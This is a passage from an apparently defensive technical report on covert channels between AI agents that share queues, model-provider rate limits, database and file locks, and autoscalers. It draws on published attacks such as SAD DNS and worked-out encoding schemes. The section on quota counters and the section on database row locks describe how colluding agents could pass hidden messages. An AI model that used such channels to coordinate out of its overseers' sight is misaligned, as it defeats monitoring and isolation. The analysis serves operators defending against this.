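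*Delay-Privacy Tradeoff in the Design of Scheduling Policies* (Kadloor and Kiyavash, 2015) proves that round robin is the most private work-conserving policy, which seems to contradict this. But Kadloor and Kiyavash measured B's error in estimating A's pattern of use, whereas Gong and Kiyavash measured the information B gains about exact arrival times. Gong and Kiyavash add that an earlier proof in favour of round robin let B submit jobs of any size, however small, while theirs requires all jobs to be equally long. The ranking of work-conserving policies therefore depends on what B may submit and what B wants to know.

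Measured leakage also depends on how well B probes. *Optimal strategies for side channel leakage in FCFS packet schedulers* (Shintre, Gligor and Barros, 2015) found that better-spaced probes could increase leakage by up to 1,000% over an earlier strategy with the same average probe rate. An operator who finds little leakage using one simple probe pattern therefore hasn't established an upper limit on leakage from that queue.

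Kadloor and colleagues weighed privacy against delay and proposed a policy called accumulate-and-serve. The scheduler collects jobs for T slots, then runs all of one user's jobs followed by all of the other's. B can learn at most how many jobs A submitted in each batch. If B tries to estimate A's count over shorter periods of c slots, B's mean squared error is at least 1 − c/T times the error from guessing based on A's average rate. For two-slot periods and ten-slot batches, that is 80%. *An Information Theoretic Study of Timing Side Channels in Two-user Schedulers* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion with a measure based on entropy. As batches get longer, B learns almost nothing, but a job may wait up to T slots longer.

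The table below gives delays for an example from Kadloor and colleagues, in which two users submit jobs at random, averaging 0.2 and 0.45 jobs per slot.

| Policy | Covert capacity, bits per slot | What B learns if an honest A submits few jobs | Average slots from submission to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-come-first-served | 0.81 | Everything | 1.9 |
| Round robin | 0.69 | Everything | 1.9 |
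| Accumulate-and-serve, ten-slot batches | At least 0.33 if A's jobs run first | At most the total per batch | At least 9 |
| Fixed slots | 0 | Nothing | 8.4 |

Round robin has the same average as first-come-first-served because all jobs are equally long and neither policy wastes a slot. Fixed slots are slow here mainly because the busier user needs 90% of its half of the worker's time. Under accumulate-and-serve, a job waits five slots on average for its batch to close and about three more for other jobs in the batch, then takes one to run. (The paper's own upper bound comes out lower, at about seven. But at light load the same formula contradicts the delay that the paper states, so it probably contains an error.)

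A variant of fixed slots has shorter delays. It recalculates each user's share of the slots at regular intervals, based on recent use. In this example, jobs take 5.3 slots on average once the shares have settled. The variant's privacy guarantee has the same form, with the length of the interval in place of T.

The guarantees for both policies assume that A is honest, but a deliberate sender can signal through the batch totals. If A submits anything from zero to nine jobs in each ten-slot batch, and B submits one job that runs after them, B receives log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits per batch. This is about 40% of the first-come-first-served capacity.

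### Queues in workflow systems

Orchestration systems contain the queues and servers of queueing theory, often under other names. In Temporal, which runs multi-step programs and resumes them after failures, worker processes take tasks from named task queues, and a task stays in its queue until a worker has room for it. Airflow, a scheduler for batch jobs, has pools with a fixed number of slots, and tasks wait when their pool is full. Kubernetes groups containers into pods and assigns each pod to a machine. A pod stays pending until some machine has enough spare processor time and memory. In each system, one job can lengthen another's wait if they share the queue, the pool or the machines.

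Priorities change who waits. If A outranks B in Kubernetes, A's new pod may cause the scheduler to evict B's, which is a much clearer signal than a delay but also more conspicuous. If B outranks A, this resembles the strict priority described above, but the protection is incomplete. Kubernetes normally gives an evicted pod up to 30 seconds to shut down, so B may still notice that another pod was evicted to make room for it. Automatic retries of failed tasks also add noise.

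B may not have to time anything itself. Temporal gives the code that performs a task the times when the task was scheduled and started. Airflow's pool page shows how many slots are in use and how many tasks are waiting, and Kubernetes events can show why a pod is pending, such as no machine having enough processor time. Whether B can read this information depends on its permissions and tools, and the information has to reach the model as text. A language model doesn't run while its job is waiting, so without a timestamp or something similar in its input, it can't distinguish a one-second wait from a one-hour wait.

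### What the models leave out

With many workers, B can no longer work out the number of A's jobs from its wait, since B waits only when every slot is full, and then only until the first run ends. To make B wait, A has to fill every slot that other agents leave free, and may fail if one of them finishes early. If the platform responds to a long queue by adding workers, A has to fill those as well.

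Variable job lengths make B less certain of what A sent, because one long run from A can look like several short ones. But A may also be able to choose how long its runs last, which gives it more symbols to send than in the models, where all jobs are the same length.

Model inference adds variation because response time depends on the length of the answer and the load at the provider. This variation hides part of the wait if B sees only when its job finishes. If B also sees when the job started, it can exclude its own inference time, but A's runs still hold their slots for unpredictable periods. Coarse timestamps matter less, since Kubernetes records pod status changes to the second, which would hide a wait of a few milliseconds but hardly affects one of several minutes.

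There appears to be no published measurement of a queueing channel between agents on an orchestration platform. The closest measurements come from network equipment. Kadloor and colleagues describe work in which an observer sent evenly spaced pings to a home user's router, and the round-trip times rose and fell with the user's web traffic. Beams and colleagues reproduced this on a home Wi-Fi router and, with more effort, found some leakage on a fast data-centre switch. These results can't be converted into a rate for an agent platform, because both tests concern side channels and a packet passes through a router in a tiny fraction of the time an agent's run takes.

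## What documentation and network experiments show about shared rate limits and quotas

Two agents with separate machines, queues and databases may still share an allowance from a model provider. Providers publish the rules for these allowances, so an operator can find out without an experiment what Agents A and B share and what B would learn from a response. No one appears to have published a measurement of agents signalling through a model quota. The best experimental evidence comes from internet software, where two studies read hidden rate limits well enough to attack real servers.

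### Three ways to count requests

Suppose a gateway allows 60 requests a minute, and A sends 60 at once at 12:00:50. How long B has to wait depends on how the gateway counts requests.

- **Fixed window.** The gateway counts the requests in each clock minute, refuses any beyond 60, and starts again from zero when the next minute begins. B can make a request at 12:01:00.
- **Sliding window.** The gateway records when each request arrived and counts those from the past 60 seconds. B has to wait until 12:01:50, when A's requests are a minute old.
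- **Token bucket.** The gateway keeps a store of up to 60 tokens and adds one each second. Each request takes a token, and the gateway refuses requests when none are left. B can make one request at 12:00:51 and another every second after that.

With a fixed window, A's requests stay on the counter until it resets, and both agents can time their actions by the reset. A token bucket refills gradually, so the effect of A's requests fades. If A spreads its 60 requests evenly over the minute and nobody else is active, the bucket stays almost full and B can detect almost nothing. For B to detect A's requests, A has to send them in a burst and B has to check soon afterwards.

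Anthropic's *Rate limits* says that the company's model service uses a token bucket and may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. The service can then reject requests even during a short burst.

### Who shares a quota, and what a response reveals

OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes limits for organizations and the projects within them, but not for individual users. Anthropic sets limits for the organization and lets customers add lower ones for workspaces, the subdivisions of an account. Google limits Gemini use by project, not by key, and *Rate limits and quotas* from Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, says the limits cover every application and IP address that uses the project. Giving A and B separate keys therefore doesn't separate their quotas. Giving them different models may not either, because some OpenAI models share a limit, as do some Anthropic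 models.

A workspace limit only partly separates workspaces. In Anthropic's example, an organization has 40,000 input tokens a minute and limits one workspace to 30,000. Other workspaces can use the remaining 10,000, plus whatever the limited workspace leaves unused. If A is in the limited workspace and B is in another, B may have anything from 10,000 to 40,000 tokens a minute available, depending on how much A uses. B's allowance would be independent of A only if B had a fixed quota that A couldn't draw on.

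Ordinary responses include the remaining allowance in headers, which are short labelled fields. OpenAI's headers can show how many requests and tokens remain and when each limit resets. One of its sample responses shows 59 of 60 requests left. Anthropic's headers are similar, but they round remaining tokens to the nearest thousand. Anthropic doesn't mention rounding requests. With a limit of two million tokens, the rounded count can still take about 2,000 values, so other agents' traffic would probably obscure A's signal more than the rounding does.

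A refused request returns HTTP status 429, the standard code for too many requests. Anthropic's error messages identify the limit the caller exceeded and often include a waiting time. An error quoted in *Multiple Apps with Separate API Keys Under One OpenAI Account*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, also gives the limit, the amount already used and the amount requested. An agent that never sees the response headers could learn the amount used from such a message.

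Some rate-limit errors reveal past activity. Anthropic limits how fast an organization's use of a model can grow by capping it at the organization's recent peak use per minute plus a fixed step. The error message usually includes both this ramp limit and the step. If B triggers the error, it can subtract the step from the limit to learn the organization's recent peak, which A may have caused.

OpenAI returns a different code, 503, when a model is overloaded. Overload depends on demand from all of the provider's customers, so in principle it could link agents in different organizations. But a single agent's share of that demand is presumably too small to notice.

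### What reaches the agent

The headers go to the software that makes the request, usually the agent's harness or a gateway. They reach the model only if that software copies them into the model's input, or if the agent can run code that calls the provider directly. A gateway can remove the headers and replace detailed errors with a generic one.

A visible counter is a storage channel. If the gateway hides the counter, B observes only whether its request succeeds, fails or takes longer than usual.

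Automatic retries can also hide the failures. OpenAI's official libraries retry many 429 and 503 errors, so B may receive only a slow success, and it can't notice the delay without a timestamp or something similar. OpenAI also advises callers to add a small random delay to each retry and, when the error doesn't include a waiting time, to wait longer after each failure. Both practices make the delay that A causes harder to measure.

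Retries can also create false signals. OpenAI counts unsuccessful requests towards the per-minute limit and warns that nested retry loops multiply requests. Several honest agents that keep retrying could hold a quota at its limit after A has stopped, so B would read a 1 where A meant to send a 0.

### An estimate for a defender

The lowest limit that Anthropic lists for several of its models, including Claude Opus 5, is 1,000 requests a minute. Suppose that under this limit, the other agents' requests per minute have a standard deviation of 20, and B reads a visible counter once a minute. A sends a message by choosing to make 0, 80, 160 and so on, up to 880 requests each minute. B picks the right level unless the other agents' total is more than 40 requests, or two standard deviations, from its average. With 12 levels, the counter carries log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits a minute.

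If the variation follows a normal distribution, B picks the wrong level about once in 24 minutes. Correcting those errors reduces the rate to about 3.3 bits a minute, though closer levels and a better code would recover some of the loss. With or without the correction, the rate is about 0.06 bits a second, below the 0.1 at which Gligor's guide starts to recommend action, but the channel could still carry one of his 64-bit encryption keys in about 20 minutes.

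The estimate assumes that B knows the other agents' average use and that their use in one minute does not depend on the minute before. With a token bucket, A must also make its requests in a burst just before B reads the counter. The most doubtful assumption is that the other agents leave A nearly the whole limit. If their requests arrive independently, a standard deviation of 20 implies an average of about 400 requests a minute, which leaves A room for only 8 levels, or 3 bits. Agents that work in bursts vary more. With a standard deviation of 80 and steps of 320, A has three levels even if the others use little on average, and the rate is about 1.6 bits a minute.

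Reading the counter more often raises the channel's bit rate. If B reads it every ten seconds, A can use only a sixth as many requests per reading, but the random variation also shrinks by a factor of about 2.4, provided the other agents' use in each interval is independent. A can then send one of five levels per reading, so six readings a minute carry about 14 bits, or 0.23 bits a second, which is above Gligor's threshold. An operator who assumes one reading per refill period may therefore misclassify the channel.

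If the counter is hidden, B learns at most 1 bit from each yes-or-no observation, as in the earlier quota example, and A has to use all the quota the other agents leave to cause a refusal. With a visible counter, 80 requests were enough to change the level. B can learn more from a hidden counter by making requests until the gateway refuses one, since the number accepted shows how much quota was left. But this exhausts the quota for everyone, and B's burst would probably stand out in the telemetry.

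Both ways of reading a hidden counter have worked in network software: using up the limit and counting the replies, and testing whether any of the limit was left.

### The shared counter for TCP challenges

Most internet traffic travels over TCP, a protocol that numbers the data in each connection so the recipient can put it in order. When a server gets a suspicious packet that seems to belong to an existing connection, it may send the other party a "challenge ACK", a short message that checks whether the packet was genuine. From 2012, Linux sent at most 100 challenge ACKs in each fixed one-second window, counted across all connections.

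*Off-Path TCP Exploits* (Cao, Qian and colleagues, 2016) showed that an outsider who can't see a connection could use this count to detect it. The outsider sends the server a packet forged to look as if it came from the client. If the client has a connection open, the server sends the client a challenge, which leaves 99 for the rest of that second. The outsider then tries to trigger 100 challenges on its own connection and receives only 99. If the client has no connection, all 100 arrive. By repeating this with different guesses, the outsider could find the numbers needed to break the connection or insert data into it.

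The researchers tried to break connections between their own client and eight servers they had rented in Amazon data centres around the world, making ten attempts per server. They succeeded in 77 of 80 attempts (96%, though the paper says 97%), taking 44.3 seconds on average. *Investigation of the 2016 Linux TCP Stack Vulnerability*, based on almost six months of daily scans, estimates that the flaw initially affected about half of the million most popular websites.

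The counter had very little background noise because ordinary traffic rarely triggers a challenge. Because lost packets still caused errors, Cao and colleagues repeated doubtful measurements and designed their probes so that only odd counts were valid and an even count indicated packet loss.

Linux had added a separate limit for each connection in 2015, but this did not isolate the outsider's connection from the client's. A challenge that passed the separate limit still counted towards the common one, so the attack still worked. Anthropic's workspace limits are similarly nested, since every workspace's requests also count towards the organization's limit.

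The first fix came in July 2016, when Dumazet (2016), a Linux developer at Google, raised the default limit from 100 to 1,000 and made the actual limit vary randomly each second between 500 and about 1,500. Yue Cao replied that this made the attack much harder but still possible, because an attacker with enough bandwidth could make each signal larger than the random variation. Dumazet considered the remaining risk minor compared with the packet floods the limit was introduced to stop.

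Six years later, Dumazet's *tcp* patch (2022) gave each network namespace its own limit, turned off by default. A network namespace is a separate network environment within one machine, often used for containers. The new documentation, in Kicinski's *Merge branch 'tcp-tcp-challenge-ack-fixes'*, warns that the limit can allow side channels and "probably should not be enabled". Linux still limits challenges on each connection.

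### The ICMP limit behind SAD DNS

A DNS resolver looks up the internet addresses of websites for its users and stores the answers. To plant a false answer, an outsider has to guess, among other things, the port number from which the resolver sent its query. A computer that receives a packet at a closed port normally replies with an ICMP error message. Linux limited these errors with a token bucket that held up to 50 tokens and refilled at about 1,000 a second.

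*DNS Cache Poisoning Attack Reloaded* (Man, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack called SAD DNS, which uses this bucket to find the port. The outsider sends packets to 50 ports under a forged address. Each closed port uses up a token, but an open one does not. The outsider then sends one packet under its own address to a port it knows is closed. If it gets an error message back, a token was left, so at least one of the 50 ports was open. The outsider could complete about 20 of these rounds a second.

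Of 14 popular public DNS services, 12 were vulnerable, as were 34% of about 139,000 other resolvers open to the public. With permission, the researchers attacked a working resolver that handled about 70 million queries a day, planting false answers only for their own test domain. All 40 runs succeeded. The 20 daytime runs took 504 seconds on average and the 20 runs after midnight took 410, a difference the researchers attribute to lighter traffic at night. But the daytime runs ranged from 13 to 1,404 seconds, so the 94-second gap between the averages could easily be chance. These times also include delaying the genuine answer and guessing a second number, so they don't measure the channel's speed.

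Here too, Linux limited error messages to one a second for each destination. But it checked the common limit first, and took a token from the common bucket even if the per-destination limit then blocked the message. The forged packets could therefore drain the bucket even if they all used a single address.

Here too, the first repair added noise. Linux developers randomized the limit in October 2020, according to BlueCat's *Temporary workaround for SAD DNS*, and Packet Storm's *DNS Cache Poisoning Is Back From The Dead* gives the range as 500 to 2,000 messages a second. ISC, which maintains the DNS software BIND, says only that the patch made the attack "less feasible" (*SAD DNS*). Dumazet's *icmp* patch (2024) then reversed the order of the checks. Dumazet explains that Linux now checks the per-destination limit first and takes a token from the common bucket only if that check succeeds.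 Forged packets that all use one address can therefore no longer drain the bucket quickly.

Stopping the replies may not be enough. The Hacker News' *DNS Cache Poisoning Attacks* (2021) reports a later attack that works even when the computer doesn't respond to the probes. The attack detects whether the probes have changed a table with limited space, whereas SAD DNS relied on a rate limit. Model providers have both kinds of limit. A per-minute quota refills by itself, but in OpenAI's batch service, which processes large sets of requests in the background, the tokens in a job such as A's count against the queue limit until the job is complete.

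### From packets to model requests

Like the counters used in both attacks, a model quota is a shared counter that both parties can change and that affects what the observer gets back. Because the separate limits failed, an operator who adds a limit for each agent should check whether the shared limit can still cause B's requests to fail, and whether A's refused requests count towards it.

The ICMP bucket recovered in about 50 milliseconds, while a model quota takes about a minute to refill from empty, so the same kind of yes-or-no signal would be roughly 1,200 times slower. The probe packets cost almost nothing and could carry forged addresses, whereas a successful model request costs money and the provider can trace it to a key. A busy model quota also has far more background noise than the TCP counter did.

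In other ways, two cooperating agents would have an easier task. Both network attacks used side channels, whereas a deliberate sender can choose a larger signal and repeat it. But the attackers had worked out in advance what to send and when to count the replies, and in the TCP attack they first took about seven seconds to align their probes with the server's clock. A and B would need a similar plan and a way to coordinate their timing, and these experiments don't show that two agents could work these out without help.

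### Daily quotas and spending caps

Limits that reset less often make slower channels. Google resets its daily request quotas at midnight Pacific time, which gives all agents on a project a common clock. If B can only check whether the quota has run out, and does so once a day, it learns at most 1 bit a day.

Spending caps are usually monthly. Anthropic's standard caps range from $500 to $200,000. Once an organization reaches its cap, all its requests fail until the next month starts or it obtains a higher limit. These failures have their own error code and no retry header, so B could distinguish them from ordinary rate limiting. OpenAI lets customers set a hard monthly limit for an organization or project, and exceeding it also produces 429 errors. OpenAI's spending alerts don't interrupt requests, so B would notice one only if it could read the notification.

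A monthly cap can carry more than 1 bit a month because the time at which requests start to fail also carries information. If B checks every hour and A can choose the hour, a 30-day month offers 720 possibilities, or about 9.5 bits. But A would have to use up the rest of the cap within the chosen hour, which would stop every other agent in the organization from working, and few operators would miss that.

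A usage report, the equivalent of Lampson's bill, is a less conspicuous channel. If B can read the report, A can signal by varying its usage slightly, long before the organization reaches its cap. An operator can hide the report from B but can't hide the effects of the cap.

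## What experiments show about file locks and database rows

A lock can be a less noisy signal than the model quota, which every agent on an account shares. If only Agents A and B ever request a particular lock, nothing else changes its state, and B almost always reads it correctly. Researchers have sent thousands of bits a second through locks on ordinary computers, with less than 2% of the bits wrong. None of these experiments involved AI agents, and most relied on a program that could time its own waits to within a few millionths of a second.

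### How a lock becomes visible

A lock lets one program at a time use a resource such as a file. If another program already holds the lock, a program that requests it can either wait or choose to get an error immediately. Either outcome reveals that the lock is held, as in Lampson's interlock example.

A mandatory file lock affects every program. Windows, for example, blocks ordinary reads and writes to a part of a file that another program has locked exclusively. Linux file locks are advisory, so they affect only programs that ask for the lock. This doesn't help a defender, because a sender and receiver who want to communicate will both ask for it. The sender doesn't need write permission to lock the receiver out, because the Linux call flock grants an exclusive lock even on a local file opened only for reading.

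### File locks across sandboxes and virtual machines

Shen, Zhang and Qu (2022), in *MES-Attacks*, measured several such channels on a four-core desktop computer running Ubuntu 16.04 and Windows 10. The sender held a lock briefly to send a 1 and left it free to send a 0, while the receiver kept requesting the lock and timing its waits. With flock, the channel carried 7,182 bits a second with a 0.6% error rate, which implies a capacity of about 6,800 bits a second. At that capacity, sending 32 bits would take about five milliseconds, compared with an hour over the noisy quota channel described earlier.

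Putting the sender in a sandbox reduced the flock rate by only 3%. Between virtual machines, file locks still carried about 6,000 bits a second, but only when both machines could read the same file. The channel worked on KVM and Hyper-V but not on VMware Workstation, where the two machines didn't wait for each other. Shen and colleagues didn't test containers, though they expect the method to work where containers share files.

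The paper's highest rates come from a Windows Event rather than a lock. An Event is an object that lets one program wait until another wakes it. The Event channel carried 13,105 bits a second when each signal stood for one bit, and about 15,100 when each stood for two. The paper suggests that many pairs of processes could together reach tens of megabits a second. That figure is extrapolated from one pair to the thousands of processes the computer can hold, but its four cores couldn't run them all at full speed.

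### Lock lists that containers could read

B can sometimes detect a lock without trying to acquire it. Linux lists the machine's file locks in /proc/locks. Gao, Gu and colleagues found in *ContainerLeaks* that containers could read locks from the whole host in this file, although containers are supposed to see only their own part of the system. When the researchers last checked, in November 2016, four of five commercial container clouds exposed the full list and the fifth exposed part of it.

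In *A Study on the Security Implications of Information Leakages in Container Clouds* (2018), Gao, Steenkamer and colleagues used the list of file locks to send data between two containers on one machine in a commercial cloud. The containers shared no files. The sender locked its own files, and the receiver looked for those locks in the list. With eight locks, the channel carried about 5,150 bits a second, and with 32 it carried 22,186. This was a storage channel because the receiver did not have to time any waits. For comparison, they sent data by changing the machine's free memory, which every container affects. That channel reached only 13.6 bits a second, partly because allocating and freeing memory takes time.

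Linux 4.9 fixed part of the leak by hiding the process numbers of other containers' locks, but Gao and colleagues could still see how many locks there were and which files they were on. Later kernels may behave differently, so an operator should check what the list of locks shows from inside a container on their own platform. Hiding the list may not be enough. *Fun-reliable side-channels for cross-container communication* (Willison, 2025) describes a proof of concept that uses advisory locks to pass messages between containers on the same machine.

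### Waiting for the same disk

Two programs that never request the same lock may still wait for each other inside the operating system. Databases, for example, often call fsync, which doesn't return until a file's changes are on disk. Ext4, a common Linux file system, commits changes to all files in order through one journal. The drive also has to empty its internal cache for each fsync call.

In *Sync+Sync*, Jiang and Wang (2023) found that an fsync took 21 microseconds on its own and 43 when another program was calling fsync on an unrelated file. They used this difference to send 20,000 bits a second on a server with an ordinary solid-state drive. Docker containers achieved similar rates, while virtual machines reached about 1,200 bits a second. The channel also worked between an Ext4 partition and an XFS partition on the same drive, but not between Ext4 and Btrfs, because Btrfs doesn't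 empty the drive's cache unless the file has changed.

Other programs' disk activity can severely disrupt this channel. With a simulated mail server running eight threads, 67% of the bits were wrong at the fastest usable setting. Slowing the channel to one bit every 400 microseconds reduced the errors to 41%. By the paper's formula, the channel could then carry about 59 bits a second, the most at any setting listed for this workload, compared with about 19,000 on a quiet machine. A simulated file server, which wrote a lot of data but didn't call fsync, raised the error rate only to 1.8%.

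| Experiment | What carried the signal | Between | Bits per second | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Linux file lock | Processes | 7,182 | 0.6% |
| Shen and colleagues | Linux file lock | A sandbox and its host | 6,946 | 0.6% |
| Shen and colleagues | Linux file lock | Virtual machines (KVM) | 5,893 | 0.8% |
| Shen and colleagues | Windows file lock | Virtual machines (Hyper-V) | 6,552 | 0.7% |
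| Gao and colleagues | List of locks, 8 in use | Containers in a commercial cloud | 5,150 | 1.1% |
| Gao and colleagues | List of locks, 32 in use | Containers in a commercial cloud | 22,186 | Under 2% |
| Jiang and Wang | Disk flushes | Processes | 20,000 | 0.4% |
| Jiang and Wang | Disk flushes | Virtual machines (KVM) | About 1,200 | Already deducted from the rate |

The same delays can reveal what a database is doing even when it isn't designed to leak information. Jiang and Wang ran SQLite, a small database program, and used another program's fsync times to distinguish a query, an update to one row, an update to 1,000 rows and an insertion of 1,000 rows. They identified 115 of 120 operations correctly. Queries were easy to recognize because they flush nothing to disk and so cause almost no delay.

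### What B can learn from a row lock

PostgreSQL, the database in the LangChain product described earlier, groups changes into transactions. Either all the changes in a transaction take effect or none do. When A changes a row, PostgreSQL locks it until A's transaction ends. The table below shows what B would observe while the row is locked. The table's first three rows use options covered in Tessl's *PostgreSQL Locking*, a third-party guide.

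| What B does | What B observes |
|---|---|
| Asks to lock or update the same row | A wait until A's transaction ends, or an error if B has set a time limit |
| Asks for the lock with NOWAIT | An immediate error |
| Asks for rows with SKIP LOCKED | A result that omits A's row |
| Inserts a key that A has just inserted into a unique column | A wait, then an error if A's transaction commits or success if A cancels it |

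B gets a different error from a deadlock, in which two transactions each wait for a lock the other holds. In an example on the programming site Habr, one user updates a table from the top while another works up from the bottom. When each needs a row the other has locked, PostgreSQL aborts one transaction and lets the other continue. Deadlocks would make a slow and unreliable channel, because PostgreSQL by default waits a second before checking for one and it is hard to predict which transaction it will abort.

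PostgreSQL lets an account explicitly lock a table's rows only if it has permission to update at least one column. If A and B can both lock rows in a table, they can usually leave each other messages in it, so by Kemmerer's rule the lock adds little as a channel. But other features work as channels without permission to write to a common row.

An advisory lock is a number that applications agree to treat as a lock. By default, any account can take one without permission on any table, so two agents that use the same database can share an advisory lock even if they have no tables in common. Giving each agent its own database stops them from competing for the same advisory lock, but one agent may still be able to see the locks the other holds. PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking* describes a view called pg_locks that lists the outstanding locks on the database server. The view covers every database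 on the server, and ordinary accounts can read it by default. It includes advisory locks but omits most row locks.

Unique columns can also serve as a channel. PostgreSQL can hide A's rows from B, but its duplicate checks still include them. If A has stored client number 417, B's attempt to add the same number fails, and B learns that a hidden row exists. PostgreSQL's documentation warns that such checks can create covert channels. The row remains after A's transaction ends, so B can check hours later.

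### What multi-version storage removes

In a database that relies only on locks, a reader may make a writer wait. PostgreSQL avoids this by keeping several versions of a row. A writer adds a new version, while a reader keeps using the one that was current when its query or transaction began. PostgreSQL guarantees that a reader and a writer never block each other this way. If A can only read a table and B can only write to it, A can't delay B's row updates by reading the same rows, although two writers can still make each other wait.

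The guarantee applies to ordinary reads and writes of data, not to every operation on a table. According to PostgreSQL, any query that reads a table takes a weak lock on it. That lock conflicts only with the strongest kind, which TRUNCATE needs in order to empty a table. If A reads the table and leaves its transaction open, B's TRUNCATE has to wait, even though A has only read permission. This would be hard to hide, since new queries on the table would then have to wait behind B's TRUNCATE.

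Contention can also make a transaction fail instead of wait. At its strictest isolation level, Serializable, PostgreSQL ensures that transactions give the same results as if they had run one at a time. It sometimes aborts a transaction to preserve this guarantee, and PostgreSQL's *Concurrency Control* includes a section on handling these serialization failures. A's reads can contribute to a conflict that makes B's transaction fail, but if A only reads, a third transaction must also be involved.

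PostgreSQL also can't delete old row versions that A's open transaction might still need to read. If A keeps the transaction open for hours, B's queries may slow down as the old versions accumulate.

### Databases with several levels of secrecy

Researchers studied these problems in the 1980s and 1990s, when governments wanted to keep data with different secrecy levels in one database. Under the usual rules, a secret transaction could read unclassified data but not change it, and an unclassified transaction couldn't read secret data. In the running example, A would be secret and B unclassified.

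The standard way to coordinate transactions was two-phase locking, in which a transaction acquires all the locks it needs before releasing any. When a secret transaction reads an unclassified row, it locks the row and usually keeps the lock until it finishes. An unclassified transaction must then wait to update the row. The secret transaction can therefore signal by choosing whether to cause a delay, even though it can't write unclassified data. Releasing the lock early would shorten the delay but could produce wrong results. For example, if someone moved money between two accounts while the secret transaction was adding up their balances, the total might include the same money twice.

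A safe design delays only the secret side when the two sides conflict. A restart scheme does this by letting the unclassified update go ahead and restarting any secret transaction that has read the affected row. The unclassified side never waits for the secret side's locks, but a long secret transaction may starve, meaning that it keeps restarting and doesn't finish. For example, a secret transaction might take five minutes and read all its data at the start. If unclassified users update that data at random, once a minute on average, fewer than 1% of attempts will succeed, and the transaction will take about two and a half hours on average.

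Multi-version schemes avoid these restarts by letting the secret transaction read older versions of unclassified rows. This resembles Lampson's idea of giving a confined program a private copy of a file. The drawback is stale data. To keep all results consistent, some designs make a secret transaction use versions from before the oldest unclassified transaction still running. If that transaction lasts an hour, the secret side works with data at least an hour old.

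Unique keys needed a separate solution. If a secret row already used key 417, rejecting an unclassified row with the same key would reveal that the secret row existed. Some systems accepted both rows, which is called polyinstantiation. This closed the channel, but users with secret clearance then had to decide which row was correct.

PostgreSQL doesn't track which agent has secrets, so it won't automatically make A's transactions wait or fail instead of B's. An operator can come close to this for A's reads by running them as "serializable read only deferrable" transactions, which may wait at the start for a safe snapshot of the data but after that can't contribute to another transaction's serialization failure. This works only if A doesn't need to write. If A and B both update a common task list, the old rules don't fit, because each agent has to be able to affect the other's data.

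### When agents reach the database through a tool

Agents often reach a database only through a tool that runs their queries and returns text. No one appears to have published a measurement of a lock channel between agents that work this way.

The fastest channels wouldn't work in this arrangement. A tool call and the model's next step typically take seconds, and their duration varies by far more than the 22 microseconds that Jiang and Wang's receiver had to detect. The published rates are relevant if the agents can run code in sandboxes that share a kernel or a disk, because the code can do the timing and give the model the decoded message. The receiver in *I Know What You Sync* (2024) uses a call that flushes a whole file system, and it stays aligned with the sender by reading a processor clock that is available to any process but not to a model limited to database queries.

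A tool can still pass on an error message saying that a row is locked or a key already exists, which the model can read without timing anything. If B makes a call every five seconds and each call conveys one bit correctly, the channel carries 0.2 bits a second. That is about 36,000 times slower than the file lock that Shen and colleagues measured, but still above the 0.1 bits a second at which Gligor's guide starts to recommend action.

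B sees a lock error only if A holds the lock when B's query runs. If the tool ends the transaction after every call, A's row locks disappear before A's model reads the result, so B would have to query the row during the brief period when A's own query is running. A could hold a lock for minutes if the tool leaves transactions open between calls, or if it accepts any SQL command, including one that tells the database to sleep. Duplicate-key errors don't require the calls to overlap because the stored row remains after A's call.

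A restricted tool can still provide a channel. Suppose it lets agents claim the next free task from a numbered list. If agent A claims between zero and seven tasks and no other agent claims any, agent B's next task will be one of the first eight, and B can tell from its position how many A claimed. B learns 3 bits from a single call, although neither agent can write text to the list. Claims by other agents would add noise, and A would have to complete or release its tasks before it could reuse the same signal.

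The operator should also check which PostgreSQL account the tool uses. If all agents share one account, the database gives A and B the same permissions, and only the tool's own checks can enforce a read-only rule for A. If those checks miss a command that locks rows, PostgreSQL will let A run it whenever the shared account can write.

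## What cloud measurements show about autoscaling

A pool of workers or a model quota usually has a fixed size, so whatever Agent A uses is unavailable to Agent B. An autoscaler changes the size of a pool to match demand, which relieves shortages but also makes the size depend on how busy A has been. B may be able to detect that. The available measurements come from ordinary web servers and cloud functions, not AI agents. They show that an outsider can infer what an autoscaler is doing from response times. The only bit rate they include, about 200 bits a second, is for a channel that used shared hardware, not scaling.

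### How an autoscaler works

The Kubernetes autoscaler changes the number of identical pods (groups of containers) that share a workload. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, a controller reads a metric such as average processor use every 15 seconds by default, compares it with a target and calculates

desired pods = current pods × (current metric ÷ target metric)

rounded up to a whole number. If the metric is within 10% of the target, the controller does nothing.

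Suppose A and B run code on the same service, which has four pods and a target of 60% processor use. A starts a heavy job, and the average rises to 90%. The formula gives 4 × 90 ÷ 60 = 6, so the controller adds two pods. When A's job ends, the average across the six pods falls to 40%, and the formula gives four again. But the controller uses the highest result from the past 300 seconds, so it keeps the extra pods for about five minutes in case the load rises again. This cool-down doesn't apply to adding pods. Every 15 seconds the controller can add four pods or double their number, whichever is more, up to the operator's maximum.

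Each pod also needs room on a machine, and a second autoscaler adds machines when pods don't fit. In 2021, Ben David and Bremler-Barr reported in *Kubernetes Autoscaling* how long adding machines took on Google's Kubernetes service. The table combines their observations with the current defaults for pods.

| | Pods | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Time between checks | 15 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Start-up | Under 30 seconds | About 2 minutes |
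| Delay before removal | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Shutdown | 5 seconds | About 2 minutes |

### What B could notice

B's requests may slow down when A's job starts because of the load itself, as in a queue. With scaling, B's response times also recover once the new pods are ready, and after A stops they may be shorter than usual until the autoscaler removes the extra pods. An unusually fast response can therefore mean that A was busy a few minutes ago.

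B could also notice a cold start, the delay while a platform prepares a new instance of a program. If a running machine has room for B's new pod, the pod starts in under 30 seconds. If A's pods have filled the machines, B has to wait for a new machine, which adds about two minutes and would show up in ordinary timestamps. This could link A and B even if each has its own group of pods, as long as the groups share machines. Ben David and Bremler-Barr left experiments with several tenants on one cluster to future work.

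When a pool can't grow any further, the platform may delay or refuse requests. *Kumo* (2026), a simulator of serverless clouds, models attackers who make so many valid requests that other customers' requests wait in a queue, fail or take unusually long.

B doesn't have to time anything if it can read the autoscaler's records. Kubernetes lets callers with the right permission look up the number of pods, and the autoscaler's status includes the average value of the metric. B could then see changes in load that are too small to trigger scaling. This would be a storage channel, and the operator can close it by withholding the permission.

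### What the Yo-Yo experiments measured

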